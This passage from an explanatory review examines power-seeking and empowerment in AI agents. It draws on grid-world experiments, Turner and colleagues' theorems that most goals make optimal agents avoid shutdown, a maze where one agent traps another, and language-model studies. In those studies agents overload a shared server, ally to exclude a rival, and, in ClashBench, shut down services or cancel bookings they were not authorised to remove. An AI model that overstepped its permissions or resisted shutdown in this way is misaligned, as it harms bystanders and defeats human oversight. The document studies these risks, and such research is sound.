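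The layouts make harm easier to find. The program that generates them starts the user hemmed in by boxes and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path to its goal, so the user has a lot to gain at the start and the bystander has a lot to lose. This makes sense for a test meant to expose a problem, but the rates do not measure how common the problem would be in ordinary surroundings.

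The program also measures something simpler than the definition describes. It simulates three steps, fixing the person's first action and having everyone move at random for the other two. It repeats this for each possible first action and calculates how much information the choice of first action gives about the person's final position. In an empty corridor where someone can only step left or right, the result is 0.31 bits. Full three-step empowerment in the same corridor would be two bits, because a person who chose all three steps could reach any of four places.

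Since the simulated assistant also moves at random, the calculation reflects where the assistant has left the boxes but not what it would do next. If an assistant would undo each of the bystander's moves, the bystander could still score well despite having almost no real influence. Effective empowerment was supposed to reveal this kind of loss.

The short horizon can also hide harm. A box that seals the far end of a long hallway does not reduce the bystander's measured options until the bystander comes within three steps of it. This matters less on a five-by-five grid than it would in a building. The measure also treats all positions as equally valuable, so a box on top of the bystander's goal counts as the loss of one cell, even though that may be the only cell the bystander wants to reach.

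Finally, the bystander follows a standard route-planning method, A*, and does not learn to avoid the assistant or retaliate. Yang and colleagues chose this to show that harm can arise even in the simplest case. A bystander that learned might find ways round the blockages and lose less. But it might also get in the user's way more often or less predictably, which would give the assistant a stronger reason to confine it.

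### Counting the bystander as well

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 layouts with an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, weighted equally. An assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts (96%), far above the 27% to 56% that the same objective produced in the main experiment.

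The difference comes mainly from how the layouts were made. All 110 are versions of the hand-designed map with the hallway. The walls, the boxes and the agents' starting positions are the same in every version, and only the locations of the goal and the key that opens it vary. The four exceptions all had the goal in the hallway, where it prevented the assistant from pushing the box into the bystander's way. The 106 cases are therefore closer to repeats of one finding than to separate findings.

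The test for harm was also different. In an earlier version of the paper, which describes this experiment in more detail, Yang and colleagues counted a layout as harmful if the user's empowerment was higher at the end of training than at the beginning and the bystander's was lower.

In these 106 layouts, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. An appendix to the earlier version reverses these percentages, with a rise in 51 layouts (48%) and some remaining loss in 55 (52%). Either way, the changes were small. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended about 2% above its level with a random assistant, and elsewhere it ended about 0.6% below. The joint objective mostly prevented harm and did little to improve the bystander's position.

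When the assistant also took bystanders into account, users reached their goals less often across the 106 layouts than with an assistant that served only them, and bystanders reached theirs more often. Splitting the six tokens evenly, which maximises the sum, would likewise take tokens from Red if Red had started with all six. Yang and colleagues leave open whether an assistant should make this trade-off, since that depends on whose interests it is there to serve.

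Unequal weights would give results in between. In the hallway, where the user had nothing to gain from the bystander's confinement, even a very small weight on the bystander's options should make the assistant pull the box back. Where the two people's interests conflict, a small weight achieves little. With the six tokens, an assistant working for Red would leave Blue one token only if it weighted Blue's empowerment at more than about 0.22 times Red's. With a weight of 0.3, it would still keep the other five for Red.

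Yang and colleagues trace their joint objective to van der Heiden and colleagues, but theirs adds two separate amounts of empowerment, while the earlier objective uses a single channel from everyone's actions to the state of the world. In the hall light example, an assistant that maximised the sum would gain from keeping both people away from their switches, but one that maximised the earlier objective would not.

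Either way, the assistant has to know who the bystanders are and what each of them can do. Yang and colleagues doubt that this is realistic when there are many bystanders. For example, an assistant that books meeting rooms would need to consider everyone who might want a room, including people who have not yet asked.

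## Agents with ordinary goals, as a comparison

In the grid worlds with a bystander, an assistant that worked towards one person's known goal often disempowered the bystander, so an agent can crowd out others even without a reward for keeping options open. There is also a mathematical argument that most agents with ordinary goals will keep their options open as a means to those goals.

### The average value of a position

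Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. Money gives power in this sense because it helps with most goals. They represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the world. To measure the POWER of a state, they draw reward functions at random, work out how much an optimal agent starting there would earn under each, and average the results:

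$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards under reward function $R$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between zero and one, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent does not control where it starts, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

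Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there picks the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. With $k$ states within one step where the agent can stay, POWER is $k/(k+1)$. Like empowerment, it rises with each new option, but by less each time.

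Turner and colleagues describe two starting points that have the same empowerment at every horizon but different POWER. From the first, the agent can choose its halfway position and its final position independently, while from the second, a single choice determines both. POWER is higher at the first because some goals reward a particular stop on the way as well as a particular destination.

### Why most goals favour more options

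Suppose a corridor to the left leads to one room, a corridor to the right leads to two, and an agent stays permanently in whichever room it enters. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 points can be assigned to the rooms in six ways. The highest reward is in the left room in two of these and in a room on the right in the other four. Whenever the left room has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of either room on the right makes going right optimal.

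Turner and colleagues extend this swapping argument to larger environments. An action tends to be optimal if the futures it opens include a copy of the futures that another action opens, with only the states relabelled, and if the agent has no other route to either set of futures. This condition is hard to meet exactly, but it is looser for an agent that cares only about its average reward in the very long run, because only the states and cycles in which it can end up have to match. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so most reward functions make it optimal for such an agent to avoid shutdown.

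The proofs assume a finite world, an agent that sees the world's full state, and an optimal policy. "Most" means only that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer. It does not mean most of the goals a designer would choose.

These proofs model other agents only as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Hibbard similarly expected agents to restrict their competitors. But Turner and colleagues write that nobody yet formally understands whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others.

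One of their smaller results is that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, or 0.01 with a discount factor of 0.99. A patient agent therefore gains almost no POWER by taking a resource now if it could certainly take it one step later and give it back just as easily. A rival that might take the resource first removes that certainty and may give the agent a reason to hurry, as in the bathroom problem, where an agent goes in only because the other one might.

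### Options as a means and options as the reward

In the six-token example, Red might have an ordinary goal that assigns a random reward to each number of tokens it could spend, from zero to six. Red has four possible outcomes with three tokens, for a POWER of 4/5, and seven with all six, for a POWER of 7/8. Extra tokens never hurt Red, so taking Blue's is always one of its optimal choices.

But Red *needs* Blue's tokens only if its goal is best met by spending four, five or six, as it is for three of the seven goals (43%). For the other 57%, Red does just as well with its own three, and even the slightest penalty for taking Blue's would make it leave them alone. An empowerment maximiser gains from Blue's tokens in every case, and would accept some penalty to get them.

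In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or north-east, to one with a POWER of 2/3. An agent rewarded for POWER would always go north, but going north is optimal for only a third of random goals, because for most goals it is a detour.

An ordinary goal can therefore give an agent a reason to stop. An agent that needs one working token for one job has no use for a second. But uncertainty weakens this reason. If each token works nine times in ten, one token gives the agent a 90% chance of success, two give it 99% and three 99.9%. Another token always helps a little, so the agent stops only when the drawbacks of taking one outweigh the small improvement. An agent whose goal has no upper limit, such as profit, may never have a reason to stop.

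An agent rewarded for options keeps gaining until it reaches a limit like the three-token cap, whether or not it has finished a job. It also tends to hoard tokens, whereas an agent that needs them for a purpose will eventually spend them and may then release any left over.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

The proofs cover only optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that agents can tend to seek power without being optimal. A decision rule is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. In their example, a rule for the video game Pac-Man takes a number from one to six. If the number is one, the character runs into a ghost and dies. Otherwise, he survives to reach some fruit. The rule keeps him alive for five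 settings out of six, although it optimises nothing. A rule that chose the ghost at every setting would not be retargetable.

This makes the result much broader but less informative about motive. A program that picks outcomes at random also satisfies the criterion, because there are more ways to be alive than dead, but it would make no effort to keep its options open if someone tried to close them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, since designers want to direct a system towards many tasks.

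A further objection, which Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote, is that rewards shape a network during training without ensuring that it keeps seeking reward in new situations. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) responds by considering the many goals that would fit the same training record. If the agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state it can keep revisiting changes none of the rewards it received in training. The swapping argument then applies again, if the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. This supports a prediction that the agent will avoid shutdown, but not that it will take another agent's food.

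Designers also choose reward functions deliberately, whereas the theorems count all rearrangements equally. Turner and colleagues accept this, but reply that it may be hard to specify a reward that creates no bad incentive. This is a reasonable warning, but in making it they give up the claim that counting rearrangements measures how likely the behaviour is.

Even a correct theorem may not predict many of an agent's choices. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations no useful notion of power ranks the agent's options. For example, an agent might have to choose between more energy and more territory, where either choice might make some futures possible and rule out others. The argument from power predicts more when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Red's options of three tokens or all six are unusually easy to rank, because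 six tokens allow everything that three do.

### Two agents in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended POWER to two agents: Agent H, which stands for a human, and Agent A, which stands for a powerful AI. Agent H first learns the best policy for each of many random reward functions, while Agent A moves at random. The researchers then freeze H's policies and train A against them, on many reward functions of its own. A therefore learns exactly how H behaves, while H never adapts to the trained A. They chose this order to represent an AI that learns much faster than people.

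The agents' goals are statistically independent, so knowing one agent's goal gives no information about the other's. The goals can still conflict because each agent's reward depends on the state, which is the pair of both agents' positions, so each agent may prefer that the other be in a particular place.

The maze has 31 open cells on a seven-by-seven grid. The agents can share a cell, so there are 961 possible pairs of positions. Harris and simonsdsuo compared two of these pairs for short-sighted agents, with a discount factor of 0.1. H stood in the same cell in both. In one pair, A stood next to H in a corridor, where A had few moves. In the other, A stood at a junction, where it had more. The table gives H's POWER for each pair.

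| Rule | A in the corridor, next to H | A at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | 0.680 | 0.653 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | 0.640 | 0.651 |

When the agents could pass through each other, H was better off where A had fewer local options. Across all 961 pairs, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.54. Harris and simonsdsuo conclude that agents with unrelated goals are at odds by default over which states are worth having.

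A simpler explanation is that A adds noise. Suppose H has two possible moves. If A's next move is certain, H can pick the better of two random rewards, which is 0.667 on average. If A is equally likely to make either of two moves, each of H's moves leads to the average of two rewards. These averages differ less than single rewards do, so H gains less by choosing, and its expected reward falls to 0.617. At a junction, A has more possible moves, so A is harder to predict.

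The same explanation also fits their finding that A's POWER hardly depended on where H stood, since A had trained against H's fixed policies and could predict them. The effect on H thus resembles that of an erratic neighbour on an empowerment maximiser. It would disappear if the agents could pass through each other and each cared only about its own position.

When the agents could no longer share a cell, the order of the two pairs reversed, because A now blocked one of H's moves when it stood next to H. Both short-sighted agents had less POWER when adjacent, so both benefited from staying apart, and the correlation weakened to −0.45.

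For far-sighted agents, with a discount factor of 0.99, the rule worsened the correlation from −0.32 to −0.45. A's POWER was highest where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor at the upper right of the maze. This advantage appeared rather abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9. Trapping H probably helps A because A's reward depends on both agents' positions, and a trapped H is easier to keep where A wants it.

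The maze is good evidence that an ordinary goal can make it worthwhile for one agent to crowd out another. But POWER measures how much a position is worth to an agent, not how often the agent uses it, and Harris and simonsdsuo did not count how often A trapped H. The maze also contained nothing an agent could use up or store.

### Five agents and one server

A language-model experiment from March 2026 does include a shared resource. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, five agents provide image, text, video, code and voice services from one server. The server can supply 20 teraflops of computing power per round, and each agent requests between two and eight. If the requests add up to 20 or less, every agent gets what it asked for. If they exceed 20, the server cuts every allocation:

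$$P_i=P'_i\left(\frac{20}{\sum_k P'_k}\right)^2$$

$P'_i$ is what agent $i$ requests and $P_i$ is what it gets. If all five agents request four, each gets four. If all five request eight, each gets only two, and half the server's capacity goes unused.

The formula gives each agent a reason to ask for the maximum anyway. If the other four request four each, an agent that requests eight gets 5.56 instead of four, while the others drop to 2.78. If the others request eight each, an agent that requests only four gets 1.23 instead of two. Whatever the others do, asking for more never reduces an agent's own allocation. An agent that only wants to do its own task well will therefore help to overload the server, even if it places no value on keeping its options open.

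The researchers tried three sets of instructions, each for five rounds. The first told agents to put the quality of their own task ahead of avoiding an overload, the second reversed this order, and the third gave both aims without ranking them. After every round, the agents received a report on the allocations and on how much the server had cut. The server ran more efficiently under the second and third sets than under the first, but cuts still occurred under all three. Some agents kept refusing to lower their requests and counted on others to lower theirs.

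Three repetitions are too few to measure precisely how much the wording helped. The researchers recommend coordination mechanisms or hard limits in place of better prompts. The payoffs support this recommendation, because the penalty for overloading the server falls on everyone and never makes it better for an agent to request less. A limit of four teraflops per agent would remove the problem.

The researchers distinguish this joint over-demand from monopolisation, in which a few agents take most of a resource and leave another with too little to finish its task. They studied monopolisation separately, with three agents that each needed ten hours on one shared graphics processor. The hourly price rose fivefold after the first 20 hours. Each job had a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and an agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

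When this favour was free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other. They used all 20 cheap hours and finished both stages, while the second agent failed to finish its job. In some runs, the first agent said it was "creating an ally". When each favour cost $80, the alliance was temporary and there were fewer such failures.

Under the rules, at least one agent had to be left out, because 20 hours are enough for only two jobs. If the agents had taken turns, each would have finished its first stage, but none would then have had enough hours for the second stage at the higher rate. The alliance therefore raised the number of finished jobs from none to two, but it did so by excluding the second agent, which makes this resource capture, unlike the overuse of the server.

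Scarcity also mattered in *Draining the Energy Commons*. The shared reserve stayed at a sustainable level when the agents' remaining demand was below the most the reserve could renew. When demand was higher, groups ran the reserve below that level within the first 12 of 24 rounds, and within the first seven when scarcity was greater. Language-model agents can also ask for too little, as *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports.

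### Taking what a task needs

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that ordinary tasks can lead to capture. In each of its 268 test cases, a program or a booking already occupies something that an agent needs for a new task, such as disk space, a file lock, graphics memory or a meeting room. The agent has enough privileges to remove that program or booking, but nobody has told it that it may.

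Across 17 language models, agents completed their own task and made the existing task fail in 44.5% of runs. One agent shut down a running service to free a graphics processor for a training job, and another cancelled a team's recurring meeting to book the room for a client. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of all runs, so most did not take the resource because they had overlooked the conflict.

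The kind of resource made a large difference. Agents displaced the existing task in 54.5% of runs where it held a lock or a reservation, compared with 13.9% where both tasks could run at the same time but more slowly. Telling agents to avoid affecting existing work lowered the overall rate by about six percentage points.

Xie and colleagues built a conflict into every case, so these rates do not show how often agents displace other work in normal use. The researchers also do not treat this behaviour as evidence of a lasting power-seeking objective. The agent that cancelled the meeting needed only one room and had no reason to take a second.

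### What is left for an option-preserving reward to add

If an empowerment maximiser displaced another program in one of these tests, that alone would be little evidence about its reward, because agents with ordinary tasks displace other programs in nearly half of all runs. In some settings, the option-preserving reward might even make an agent less demanding. Suppose one of the five agents on the server maximises its one-step empowerment, senses only its own allocation, and can request any whole number from two to eight. If it can predict the others' requests, its seven possible requests lead to seven different allocations. Its empowerment is then 2.81 bits whether or not the server is overloaded, so it has no reason to raise its requests.

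The incentive changes if the agent can store computing power, as it did when the agents that shared food had a larder. An agent rewarded for keeping its options open then has a reason to keep collecting after its last job is done, whereas an agent that only wants to complete its jobs would have that reason only if it expected more work. The clearest sign of an option-preserving reward would therefore be how much computing power an agent keeps after it finishes, and whether it gives any up when another agent needs it.

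A fair test would put three agents in turn into the same shared world, one with a task it can finish, one with a goal it can always pursue further, and one rewarded for empowerment. Ji and colleagues ran part of this test in Crafter, but without rival agents, and their comparison agent was rewarded only for surviving. Comparing the empowerment agent with one rewarded for every item it collected would show whether valuing options makes an agent take more than valuing possessions does.
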